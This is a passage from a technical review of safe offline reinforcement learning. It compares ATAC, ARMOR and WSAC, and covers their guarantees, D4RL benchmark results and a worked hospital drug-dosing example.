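| hopper-medium-expert | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| hammer-expert | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

On hopper-medium, more than 90 per cent of the policies beat the behaviour policy. On hopper-medium-replay, the typical policy earned over six times the behaviour policy's return, but at least 30 per cent of the policies earned almost nothing compared with the behaviour policy. On both medium-expert datasets in the table, more than half of the policies did worse than the behaviour policy.

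More than half the policies beat the behaviour policy on 11 of the 16 datasets, not counting the human and cloned datasets discussed below. Cheng and colleagues write that on the other five, more than 60 per cent of policies came within 80 per cent of its performance, but their own figures show that only about 40 per cent did on hammer-expert.

The ATAC paper calls the overall result remarkable because the pool includes policies from unfinished training and from runs with badly chosen β. That description is reasonable for a research benchmark, but these failure rates are far higher than the 5 per cent or so that safe policy improvement usually allows.

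### Raising β from zero

Someone with only a log has to choose β without seeing these scores. Importance sampling could estimate each policy's return from the log, but it often needs too much data in long tasks. In Jiang and Xie's bound, every decision multiplies the data requirement by the largest ratio between the probability that the evaluated policy gives an action and the probability that the logging policy gives it. If that ratio is 1.05 and a robot's run lasts 1,000 steps, the requirement grows by a factor of about 10²¹.

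This is why Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with β at zero in live use, raising it in steps, and going back a step if performance drops. In their experiments, the best β was often 64, which is eight steps above zero on their grid, but for halfcheetah-medium-expert it was 1/16, which is three.

Each increase in β needs enough live trials to detect a drop in recovery scores. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 2 between patients on the ward, and the hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 0.3, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. It then needs about 550 patients on each policy, or 5,500 for all ten values of β, while the original log had 600. The hospital should also compare every policy with the one for β = 0. If it compared each policy only with the previous one, several unnoticed losses of 0.2 could add up.

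For each dataset, the benchmark study used five simulator runs to evaluate every combination of ten values of β, ten seeds and nine saved networks. That makes 4,500 runs, or up to 4.5 million steps, compared with about a million steps in a typical D4RL log.

The first drop may also be severe. The theory limits how much performance is lost when β is slightly too high, but some policies in the pooled results had lost almost all of it. A cautious user would try each new value of β on a few cases first and stop early if the results are bad.

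### The failure on human demonstrations

Four of the robotic-hand datasets record people using the hand to spin a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball. Four "cloned" datasets mix such demonstrations with recordings of a policy trained to imitate them. ATAC scored below the behaviour policy on all eight. On pen-human, the demonstrators scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. None of the other offline methods compared matched the demonstrators either.

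The safety proof requires the behaviour policy to be among the candidates, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that it is not here. People may act on memories of earlier steps, and their actions may not follow a bell curve. On pen-cloned and door-human, ATAC's last network did best at β = 0, where training only imitates the data, and still fell short, so imitation itself was failing.

Memory alone cannot explain this if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. A policy that copies how often people took each action in each state would then visit the same states equally often and earn the same return. But a single bell curve may be unable to copy those frequencies. Suppose half the doctors on a ward give 1 unit of a drug and the other half give 3. The best-fitting bell curve is centred on 2 units, and since ATAC is tested at the centre of its curve, it would give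 every patient 2 units, which no doctor chose.

But more flexible policies have not solved the problem. The best method in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a diffusion model, which can represent several peaks, yet it scored only 74.2 on pen-human and 65.1 on pen-cloned. Limited data may be another cause. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the hand datasets as covering only narrow regions of states and actions. A small slip can then take the hand into a position that no demonstration covers, which leads to further mistakes.

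In all these cases, the tuning procedure has no safe starting point, because the policy for β = 0 is already worse than current practice. A hospital can test part of the assumption on its log before treating anyone with the learned policy. If a model that also uses earlier events, or that allows several peaks in its action distribution, predicts the doctors' decisions much better than the planned policy network does, that network probably cannot represent what the doctors do.

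### Later runs and newer methods

ATAC's lead in 2022 was partly due to the choice of dataset release. Cheng and colleagues took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers and compared the same CQL scores with ATAC's results on both an older and a newer release. On walker2d-medium-replay, a dataset from a two-legged walker, CQL scored 32.6, while ATAC scored 92.5 on the newer release and 21.8 on the older one.

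*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023), which shares an author with the ATAC paper, reran the methods on the newer release. It used three seeds and tuned each method over six configurations per dataset. On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets of running robots, ATAC averaged 85.9, close to the 88.0 published in 2022. CQL averaged 72.4, up from 67.2, so ATAC's lead over CQL shrank from about 21 points to about 13.

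An outside group, Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), also ran a light version of ATAC in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They compared it with their own variant, A-Crab, using eight seeds and the published values of β. A-Crab adds a weighted average of the Bellman error to ATAC's squared error. It had higher returns than ATAC on several datasets and varied less between runs on most. But the group tuned an extra setting of A-Crab over eight values for each dataset, which favours their method. They also reused the published β, so their runs don't test whether someone else could find a good value.

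*Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar and Jin, 2024) uses ATAC's objective for a different kind of actor, which chooses each action by solving a planning problem.

The best averages on the same nine datasets are now slightly higher than ATAC's. The diffusion method that scores 74.2 on pen-human averages 90.1, and *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports 91.4. The ranking varies by dataset. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 92.7 on hopper-medium, above ATAC's 85.6, but 100.6 on hopper-medium-replay, just below ATAC's 102.5. None of the three papers compares against ATAC on these datasets, so the scores come from separate experiments with different tuning.

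Differences of two or three points mean little under these conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method called Consistency-AC scores 80.7 on hopper-medium when the final model is selected using the log alone, and 99.7 when it is selected using live trials. ATAC gains a similar amount on that dataset, from 85.6 to 102.8, when the best saved network is chosen using live trials.

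The running robots are also a narrow test. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that they are the most widely studied part of D4RL, and that methods originally tested only on them can collapse on other tasks. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 55 harder tasks from OGBench, a newer collection. The 2022 study of ATAC did not include D4RL's maze or kitchen tasks, which often require stitching.

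## ARMOR: improving on a reference policy the data does not cover

ATAC's guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the log, which is often the wrong policy to compare with. For example, a robot's log may show it doing different tasks from the one its owner now wants. The recorded behaviour would then do very poorly at the new task, so beating it would prove little. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to any reference policy, including one whose actions the log does not contain.

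ATAC compares the learned policy with recorded actions in recorded states, so it cannot compare the learned policy with a reference policy that would have gone outside the data. ARMOR replaces the adversarial critic with an adversarial model of the environment. An algorithm can run any two policies in a model and compute both returns, even if neither has ever been followed.

### An adversary that chooses the model

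ARMOR starts from a class of candidate models. Each model m gives a reward R_m and next-state probabilities P_m for every action in every state. Its misfit is a sum over all records in the log:

misfit(m) = Σ [ −ln P_m(s′ | s, a) + (R_m(s, a) − r)² / V_max² ].

The version space contains every model whose misfit is within α of the smallest misfit in the class. ARMOR then solves

maximise over π: min over m in the version space of [ J_m(π) − J_m(reference) ].

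This is the robust baseline regret objective, but with a general class of models instead of separate error bounds for each state and action.

The tolerance α must be large enough to keep the true model in the version space. For the next-state part of the misfit, ln(|M|/δ) is enough, where |M| is the number of models. The proof uses the ratio of the probability a wrong model gives to the recorded next states to the probability the true model gives them. Averaged over the logs that might have arisen, this ratio is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds |M|/δ with probability at most δ/|M|. The probability that this happens for at least one wrong model is therefore at most δ. With a million models and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 16.8, however long the log is.

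Suppose that half of the ward's 80 middle-dose patients recovered, and that a model fits the rest of the log as well as the best one does. With α = 16.8, the model stays in the version space if its predicted chance of recovery on the middle dose is between 21 and 79 per cent. With 8,000 middle-dose patients, the range would shrink to between 47 and 53 per cent. For the high dose, which no one received, any value is possible unless the model class excludes it. The tolerance applies to the whole log, so a model that uses it up on the middle dose cannot also fit the low-dose data badly.

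### Why the result is no worse than any reference

The safety proof is the same as for robust regret. If the true model is in the version space, the learned policy's true gain over the reference is at least its worst-case gain, which cannot be negative because the reference is one of the candidate policies. The proof does not depend on which policy produced the log. Under the same condition, the learned policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the reference, whereas ATAC's bound with a finite log allows some loss from sampling error. ARMOR computes both policies' returns inside a model, so sampling error matters only in deciding which models to keep.

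An earlier version of the work, *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022), names these differences. It calls a policy improvement guarantee weak if the reference has to be the behaviour policy, and strong if the reference can be any candidate policy. A guarantee is robust if it holds for a range of settings known before training. ARMOR's guarantee is strong, and it is also robust because it holds for every α above the threshold.

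In 2016, Petrik and colleagues proved a robust guarantee that holds for any reference policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not cite this result in the ARMOR paper, and they believe that earlier robust guarantees were limited to the policy that collected the data. ARMOR's contribution is to extend the idea to large problems, where nobody can compute a separate error bound for every state and action.

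The proof assumes that the model class contains the true model and that the candidate policies include the reference policy, which the algorithm must be able to query in any state. A hospital's written protocol is easier to query than its doctors' habits, because someone can look up what the protocol prescribes for a type of patient the ward has never treated.

The first assumption is more demanding because a model must predict the whole next state correctly, including details that don't affect the reward. If the class contains only an approximation, the guarantee weakens by the size of the approximation error. How that error is measured matters, because a model that gives probability 0 to an event that then occurs has infinite misfit, even if it is accurate about everything else. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the approximation error through the logarithms of the probabilities,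 or smoothing the misfit.

The threshold for α is also not fully known before training. For the full misfit, the threshold in the theorem is c · ln(|M|/δ), but the constant c is not given, and |M| is infinite for a class of neural networks.

### The bound that does need coverage

A second theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall short of any other candidate π. If α is of the order of ln(|M|/δ), then

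J(π) − J(learned) ≤ order of [ ( √C(π) + √C(reference) ) · V_max/(1 − γ) · √( ln(|M|/δ) / n ) ],

where n is the number of records. C(π) measures coverage as in the bounds for critics, but with the models' squared prediction errors in place of the critics' squared Bellman errors.

The reference appears in this bound because ARMOR can fall short of π only by underestimating π's gain over the reference. A model can cause this by making π look worse than it is or by making the reference look better than it is. Good data on π prevent only the first error, so poor data on the reference make it harder for ARMOR to compete with good policies that the data cover. The bound for absolute pessimism has no term for the reference.

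With a million records, a million models, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.41 times the sum of the two square roots, leaving out the unspecified constant. If the data cover both policies perfectly, the possible shortfall is 0.82 out of a maximum return of 10. If the reference policy's C is instead 25, the shortfall rises to about 2.5. If it is 2,500, the bound exceeds 10 and is uninformative. Choosing the behaviour policy as the reference makes the reference's C equal to 1.

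In other respects this bound is better than ATAC's. It shrinks as n^(−1/2) rather than n^(−1/3), and it does not assume Bellman completeness. As Jiang and Xie point out, it also does not grow with the number of candidate policies, because how well a model fits the data does not depend on which policy is evaluated.

The two theorems imply a tradeoff in choosing α. If α is too small, the version space may exclude the true model, and then the safety guarantee fails. Making α larger than necessary is equally safe, but it admits more models in which the reference looks excellent, which leaves less room for improvement.

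### Five cells in a row

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle and gets a reward of 0.1 for reaching the leftmost cell or 1.0 for reaching the rightmost. The logged data come from a policy that always went left, and the reference policy always goes right. Nobody knows in advance that the reference policy is optimal.

Every model that fits the log agrees that going left earns 0.1. The models disagree about going right. In one of them, the agent reaches the rightmost cell. In another, it never gets there and earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the gains over the reference are as follows:

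| Learned policy | Gain if going right works | Gain if going right fails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Choose a direction by coin toss | −0.45 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Copy the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy goes left, the adversary picks the model in which the reference does best. A policy can avoid a negative worst case only by copying the reference wherever the log has no data, so ARMOR goes right and earns 1.0.

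A policy chosen by absolute pessimism would go left, because left gives a certain 0.1 and the worst case for going right is 0. Its return would be 0.9 below the reference policy's. As the earlier version by Xie and colleagues describes, if the data do not cover the reference, the policy with the best worst-case return can be worse than the one already in use.

The example favours ARMOR because the reference happens to be excellent. If the rightmost cell gave no reward and nothing in the log showed this, ARMOR would still go right, and would receive a reward of 0 where the recorded behaviour received 0.1. ARMOR copies the reference because any departure from it might do worse, without any evidence that going right is good.

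### The same log with three different references

The three-action example from ATAC makes this clearer. Action A pays 0.4, B pays 0.8, and C never appears in the log. Suppose the log is long enough to fix the values of A and B, while the models in the version space give C every value from 0 to 1. The learned policy then depends on the reference:

| Reference | Learned policy | Guaranteed gain | Return if C pays 0 | Return if C pays 1 |
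|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | Always B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always C | Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half A, half C | Half B, half C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the reference policy always chooses C, switching to B gains 0.8 minus C's reward, which is −0.2 in the model where C's reward is 1. Keeping C has a gain of 0 in every model. ARMOR therefore keeps C, even if C's true reward is 0 and the log contains thousands of examples of B with a reward of 0.8. The guarantee still holds in that case because the learned policy does as well as the reference, although both get a reward of 0.

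ARMOR would give up C only if C's value were below 0.8 in every model in the version space. For instance, if the designers knew that C's value could not exceed 0.7, switching to B would guarantee a gain of at least 0.1. They would have to build that knowledge into the model class, since the log contains no data on C.

With the reference that mixes A and C, ARMOR replaces A with B and keeps the probability of C unchanged. Taking C less often would risk a loss if C is good, and taking it more often would risk a loss if C is bad. SPIBB would do the same here.

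A learned policy can therefore copy the reference's unrecorded actions and still improve on it elsewhere. Suppose the ward's new protocol prescribes the high dose for one group of patients and the low dose for everyone else. If the data establish that the middle dose is worth 6 and the low dose 5 for the other patients, ARMOR switches them to the middle dose. This gains 0.9 per patient after discounting, in every model. The first group stays on the high dose, whether or not it is the best dose for them.

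### Why repeated runs stop helping

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that repeatedly feeding ARMOR's output back in as the new reference does not lead to the best possible policy. They call a policy a fixed point if ARMOR, given that policy as the reference, can return it unchanged. This happens exactly when no other candidate beats the policy in every model of the version space.

In the three-action example, the fixed points are all the mixtures of B and C. A policy that sometimes takes A is not a fixed point, because B is better than A in every model. B is better than C in some models and worse in others, so no mixture of the two is better than another in every model. One run of ARMOR removes A, and a second run changes nothing. This is true even for the policy that takes C half the time, although always taking B would increase its expected reward by 0.4 if C's reward is 0.

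The fixed-point lemma describes these policies in general. Choose any subset of the version space and any number ψ(m) for each model in it. Then every policy that solves

maximise over π: min over m in the subset of [ J_m(π) + ψ(m) ]

is a fixed point. For the proof, suppose another policy beat the solution in every model. Adding ψ(m) to both returns would not change that, so the other policy would also have the higher minimum, which contradicts the choice of the solution. Conversely, every fixed point solves a problem of this form, with ψ(m) equal to minus its own return in m.

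Corollary 10 of the paper lists what follows for different choices of ψ:

- With ψ = 0, the solution is the absolutely pessimistic policy, so ARMOR cannot guarantee a gain over it.
- With ψ(m) = −J_m(reference), the solution is ARMOR's own output for that reference, so a second run cannot guarantee a further gain.
- With ψ(m) equal to minus the best return possible in m, the solution is the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.
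- With a subset of just one model, the solution is that model's optimal policy.

The last case covers some very bad policies. On the ward, a model in which the high dose is worth 9 fits the log, because no record contradicts it. The optimal policy in that model is to wait and then give the high dose. Its true value is 1.8, compared with 4.5 for the protocol. If the hospital used this policy as the reference, ARMOR could not guarantee an improvement, because no policy does better in that model. Running a safe method after an unsafe one therefore cannot be relied on to correct the first method's errors, so the reference has to be a policy that there is already good reason to trust.

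"Cannot be improved" here means only that no policy is certain to do better, given the version space. Several policies may tie with a worst-case gain of 0, and one of them may do better than the reference in the true model. Guaranteeing a further gain requires new records or a narrower class of models, either of which can shrink the version space.

### Highest return or lowest regret

Regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return. With one known model, the best possible return is a constant, so minimising regret is the same as maximising the return. But the best possible return differs between models, so when there are many, the two goals can require different policies.

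In the three-action example, all the sensible policies mix B and C:

| Goal | Probability of C | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case return | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Highest best-case return | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Always taking B guarantees a return of 0.8 but has a regret of 0.2 if C returns 1. Taking C a fifth of the time limits the regret to 0.16 whether C turns out good or bad. Jiang and Xie give a clearer example, in which two actions have the same worst-case regret. Tossing a coin between them halves that regret, whereas a policy that maximises the worst-case return picks only one of them.

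Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that neither return maximisation nor regret minimisation is the better goal, since each is optimal by its own measure and incomplete data cannot determine which measure to use. In ARMOR, the choice of reference policy sets the goal. They add that ARMOR includes both goals as special cases. For regret, this is true only in the sense that ARMOR will return the regret-minimising policy if someone has already computed it and supplies it as the reference. Jiang and Xie, who both worked on ARMOR, later state that regret is not a special case of the objective itself. ARMOR compares a policy with the same reference in every model, whereas regret compares it with each model's own optimal policy.

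Mixing up the two goals can make results hard to interpret. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied rules for making a single decision among several actions. The rules rank each action by its average recorded reward plus a/√n, where n is the number of records of that action. A rule is pessimistic when a is negative, neutral when a is zero, and optimistic when a is positive. They proved that, over a wide range of a, all these rules have the lowest possible worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest records, which a pessimistic rule misses when it is good and an optimistic rule picks when it is bad.

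Bhardwaj and colleagues object that these rules are pessimistic or optimistic about the return, while the theorem measures regret. The objection is reasonable, but the theorem still gives someone who cares about worst-case regret no reason to prefer the usual kind of pessimism. Xiao and colleagues do find another argument for pessimism. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have plenty of records and the other five have one each, their regret bound is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. This is because the pessimistic rule needs plenty of records for only one good action, whereas the optimistic rule needs them for all the bad actions.

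### The neural-network version

Petrik and colleagues had already found the exact problem intractable in small models, so ARMOR's practical version approximates it with gradient steps. It trains a policy network, two critics and one model of the environment. After 100,000 steps of fitting the model to the log, it repeats the following for a million steps:

1. Draw states and actions from the log and from a store of simulated experience, and use the model to predict the rewards and next states.
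2. Adjust the model and the critics to lower the learned policy's rating relative to the reference's, with penalties for Bellman error and for misfit with the log.
3. Move the policy a much smaller step towards a higher relative rating.
4. Run both the learned policy and the reference in the model, starting from recorded states, and add what they visit to the store.

The model becomes adversarial through the Bellman error. The critics lower their value estimates for the learned policy, which makes them inconsistent with the model's predictions. Training reduces this inconsistency partly by changing the model, within the limits set by the logged data. The fourth step matters most when the reference is outside the data, because it gives the critics examples of states the reference would visit.

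A weight β multiplies both penalties, so a low β works like a high α in the theory and gives the adversary more freedom. Without the misfit penalty, the model can make any reference look good, so only imitation is safe. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this on expert data from the three running robots, and ARMOR without that penalty scored within 1 point of plain imitation on each.

Most earlier methods of this kind train several models. Two of them, MOReL and MOPO, estimate uncertainty from a set of models and reduce the reward where uncertainty is high (He, 2023, *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). ARMOR uses a single model and no uncertainty estimate. The closest earlier method, RAMBO, also trains its model against the policy, but to minimise the policy's own return, which is absolute pessimism.

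To compare ARMOR with such methods, Bhardwaj and colleagues first ran it without a separate reference, using instead a network trained to imitate the logged data. On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets of running robots in D4RL, ARMOR averaged 87.6, against 88.0 for ATAC and 83.7 for RAMBO. RAMBO scored well above ARMOR on halfcheetah-medium (77.6 against 54.2) and far below it on walker2d-medium-expert (68.3 against 112.2). These results show that ARMOR's ability to accept any reference did little to lower its scores on ordinary tasks, although they come from separate papers and so do not isolate the effect of relative pessimism.

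### Tests with an expert reference

The main experiment used 14 datasets: the medium and medium-replay data of the running robots, and the human and cloned data of the robotic hand. The reference policy was a network trained to imitate an expert. The learner could query this network but did not see the expert's data. The expert often acts in ways the 14 datasets do not contain. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained ARMOR at several values of β, with four random seeds.

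Bhardwaj and colleagues count ARMOR as no worse than the reference if the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. By this criterion, ARMOR was no worse on all 14 datasets for a range of β. On 5 of these it was strictly better, meaning that its whole interval lay above the reference's. On 12 datasets the reference was strictly better than ordinary ARMOR, which had only the logged data. They take this as a rough sign that the data does not cover the reference in those cases.

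The contrast was largest for the robotic hand. When ARMOR had only the human or cloned data, it scored between −0.1 and 6.3 on the hammer, door and ball tasks. With the expert reference, it matched or exceeded the reference on all three.

However, overlapping intervals are weak evidence of safety. On pen-human, ARMOR's scores in the ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points between seeds. With four seeds, a 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 22 points on either side of the mean. If both policies varied this much, one could score 40 points less than the other and still count as no worse. Noisier results therefore make the test easier to pass. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require evidence that the actual loss is smaller. The 5 clear improvements are more convincing, since noise makes a clear improvement harder to show.

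### Starting from the reference

The learner also had a built-in advantage because it used a residual policy, meaning that its network added a correction to the reference policy's action. With a correction of zero, the result is the reference policy itself, so the learner could have passed the "no worse" test on every dataset without learning anything useful.

Bhardwaj and colleagues chose this design because a learner trained to imitate the reference on the recorded states may be inaccurate in states that the log does not contain. When they tried imitation, the resulting policy was no worse than the reference on the Hopper, Walker2d and hammer datasets they tested, but was sometimes far worse on others.

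This comparison suggests that the adversarial game did not provide the safety by itself. In theory the learner's starting point is irrelevant because the algorithm finds the best candidate, but in practice gradient steps may never reach the reference if they start far from it. The residual design at least ensures that the reference is among the candidates, as the proof requires. The experiments do not show how much the relative objective adds. A run with the same residual policy and an ordinary pessimistic objective would help, but the paper does not include one.

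Using a residual policy also limits improvement. Without a separate reference, ARMOR with a residual policy averaged 66.9 on the nine running datasets, compared with 87.6 for the standard version. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the residual policy a compromise for cases where the learner cannot start as an exact copy of the reference.

Experiments with poor reference policies show that ARMOR can improve on the reference it is given. One reference imitated random play. Another chose either the smallest or the largest action in the data, each with probability one half. The table gives the best score over ten values of β, next to the score of standard ARMOR with a reference that imitates the logged data.

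| Dataset | Imitation of the log | Smallest or largest action | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 101.4 | 37.0 | 40.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 97.1 | 79.5 | 57.6 |
| walker2d-medium | 90.7 | 55.9 | 23.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 85.6 | 64.8 | 16.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 54.2 | 19.1 | 1.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 50.5 | 17.6 | 8.2 |

Both poor references scored between −1.3 and 1.3. ARMOR almost always did at least as well. The exceptions were two values of β on halfcheetah-medium with the random reference, where ARMOR scored −0.7 and −0.3 and the reference scored −0.1. But with the same log, ARMOR did much worse with a poor reference than with one that imitated the log. The coverage bound allows for this, because the data cover the poor references badly, which makes the term C(reference) large. The residual design may also be part of the explanation.

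A hospital's reference policy should therefore be both trustworthy and well represented in the log. A trustworthy reference that the log does not cover is still safe in theory, but it may prevent the method from learning what it otherwise could from the log.

### Does the model have to be adversarial?

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the adversarial critics but fits the model only to the log, without training it against the policy. This version has no guarantee, and they note that it could do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. It averaged 84.7 on the nine running datasets, compared with 87.6 for full ARMOR. Most of the difference came from two datasets. It scored 78.4 on walker2d-medium-replay, compared with 85.6 for full ARMOR, and 82.7 on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 97.1. Its results on hopper-medium-replay also varied more between seeds, with a standard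 deviation of 23.1 compared with 4.8.

Their explanation is that the simulated experience never covers every state and action, so the adversarial critics still penalise actions outside it. If that is right, much of ARMOR's performance on these tasks comes from the part it shares with ATAC.

However, they ran this version only with a reference that imitated the log. Such a reference stays close to the data, where all the fitting models make similar predictions, so an adversary can change little. The adversarial model should matter most when the reference leaves the data. In the three-action example, a model that is merely fitted to the log must assign C a single value, which might be 0.3. Replacing C with B would then appear to gain 0.5, but if C's reward is actually 1, the change loses 0.2. A weak adversary causes the same error. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails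 if training does not come close to finding the worst model, and with neural networks this is not assured. They did not test the non-adversarial model on the 14 datasets with the expert reference, where such errors would be most likely to show.

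## WSAC: improving reward while respecting a cost limit

ARMOR and the methods before it evaluate a policy only by its expected return. In practice, "safe" often means that a policy keeps some cost, such as collisions or side effects, below a limit. Suppose the ward's drug injures the kidneys of 2 per cent of patients on the low dose and 6 per cent on the middle dose, and the hospital accepts at most 4 per cent. Moving everyone from the low to the middle dose raises the average recovery score from 5 to 6, which improves on the protocol's reward, but it also raises the injury rate to 6 per cent, above the hospital's limit.

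Subtracting a fixed penalty for each injury from the reward does not solve the problem. With a penalty of k points, the middle dose scores 6 − 0.06k and the low dose 5 − 0.02k. The highest-scoring policy gives everyone the middle dose when k is below 25 and the low dose when k is above 25. The best policy within the limit gives each dose to half the patients, and no fixed k makes it the only highest-scoring policy.

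In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) therefore treat each objective separately. They extend Soft-SPIBB by requiring that, in every state, the new policy has a non-negative average advantage over the baseline on every objective in the estimated model. The user's weights determine only which permitted policy is chosen. Soft-SPIBB's bound on the loss then holds for every objective. They applied the method to sepsis treatment, but like SPIBB, it relies on counts of records.

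### Two critics and a one-sided penalty

For larger problems, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost critic to ATAC's game. Their method, WSAC (Weighted Safe Actor-Critic), solves

actor: maximise L(π, f_r) − λ · max{ L(π, f_c), 0 } over π,

reward critic: f_r minimises L(π, f) + β · E(π, f),

cost critic: f_c minimises −λ · L(π, f) + β · E(π, f).

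As in ATAC, L is the amount by which a critic rates π's actions above the recorded ones. E penalises Bellman error, computed with rewards for the reward critic and with costs for the cost critic. The reward critic is trained to rate π's reward as low as the data allow, and the cost critic to rate its cost as high as the data allow. The actor's objective falls by λ for each unit of cost above that of the recorded behaviour, but does not rise when the cost is below it.

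Under the assumptions of ATAC's safety proof, now applied to both critics, the same argument gives for the solution π̂

reward gain of π̂ ≥ λ · (excess cost of π̂) ≥ 0.

Wei and colleagues scale returns to averages per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. The gain in reward is then at most 1, so the excess cost is at most 1/λ for any β ≥ 0. With λ = 20, the learned policy's average cost per step exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most 0.05.

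This guarantee is relative. If the doctors already injure 5 per cent of patients, WSAC may do so too, whatever the hospital's limit.

### One update

Suppose a log contains three treatments for a single decision, with an average reward of 0.62 and an average cost of 0.3. The reference is the behaviour policy, λ is 5, and the current policy uses each treatment a third of the time. In the theoretical algorithm, an action's score is its reward rating minus λ times any cost above the reference's average.

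| Treatment | Share of log | Reward | Cost | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.19 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.47 |

The last column applies PSPI's update with a step size of 1. Here β = 2 is enough to keep both critics at the true values. As the policy moves towards Z, the factor λ in the cost critic's objective starts to outweigh the penalty for errors, and ruling out errors in general requires a β of about 2λ = 10. With that β, repeated updates lead to a policy that always gives Z, which raises the reward to 0.7 at the same cost as before.

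The update has a flaw when the reference policy is random. If Z is removed and the log contains X and Y equally often, the average reward is 0.6 and the average cost is 0.3. Y's cost is still above the average, so with accurate critics the policy moves to X alone and its reward falls to 0.4. The proof by Wei and colleagues treats the reference's own penalty as zero, which is correct for a deterministic reference, but here half of the reference's actions incur a penalty. The objective above and the neural-network version avoid this problem because they average costs before comparing them.

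### Importance-weighted Bellman errors

WSAC takes its error term from A-Crab, the ATAC variant by Zhu and colleagues:

E(π, f) = max over w in W of | E_μ[ w(s, a) · (Bellman error of f) ] |.

Each w assigns weights to the recorded state-action pairs. Without weights, errors of +0.1 on X and −0.1 on Y would cancel if both pairs were equally common. A weighting that counts only Y exposes the error on Y. Averaging removes the noise that complicated ATAC's squared error, because misses above and below a correct prediction cancel. WSAC therefore doesn't need Bellman completeness.

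The weights also improve the rate. In the generalised performance difference lemma, the critic's error is averaged once over the reference policy's visits and once over the data. If W contains the ratio between the two sets of visits, each average is at most E, so β = 2 covers both. ATAC controls the squared error instead, which slows its rate to N^(−1/3). Zhu and colleagues prove that on some problems ATAC cannot reach N^(−1/2).

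With a finite log, WSAC's shortfall in reward against the reference is at most of the order of

V_max · C · √( ln(|F||Π||W|/δ) / N ) + V_max · B · ln(|F||Π||W|/δ) / N,

apart from the actor's regret. Here B is the largest weight that W allows, and C is the root mean square of the weights over the data. The bound on excess cost has the same form plus V_max/λ. The main error shrinks as N^(−1/2).

The bound on cost is weak unless λ is large. With γ = 0.99, V_max is 100, so λ = 20 allows an excess of 5, even though average costs per step can differ by at most 2. Reducing this term to 0.1 requires λ = 1,000. But a larger λ also increases the actor's regret. With PSPI's update, multiplying λ by ten requires about a hundred times as many rounds for the same bound. The theorem sets β = 2 for both critics, and the paper says only that the proof for cost is similar to the one for reward. For references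 other than the behaviour policy, a similar argument for cost requires β ≥ 2λ in the cost critic.

When the reference is the behaviour policy, the errors cancel as they do in ATAC. The guarantee then holds for every β ≥ 0, and the possible loss from sampling still tends to zero if β grows more slowly than √N.

### How far "any reference policy" reaches

Wei and colleagues write that WSAC can outperform any reference policy at the same level of safety, but their theorem requires W to contain the ratio of the reference policy's visits to the data's. If the log has no high-dose patients, that ratio is infinite for a protocol that prescribes the high dose, so the theorem does not apply. ARMOR's guarantee would still cover the reward of such a protocol if ARMOR's model class contains the true model.

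Poor coverage of an action is less of a problem when the policy rarely takes that action. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, a policy takes an action with probability ε and the data contain it with frequency ε². With ε = 0.01, the largest ratio is 100, but C is at most √2. If a reference policy used the high dose for 20 per cent of patients and the log contained it for only 0.02 per cent, C would be about 14. It would then take about 200 times as much data to make the main error term as small as it would be with perfect coverage.

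### Why a penalty instead of a dual variable

The usual way to enforce a cost limit is a primal-dual method. It maximises reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the policy's estimated cost is above the limit and lowering λ when the estimate is below the limit. On the ward, an early policy might give everyone the high dose. We cannot tell from the log how many injuries that would cause, so the method may move λ in the wrong direction.

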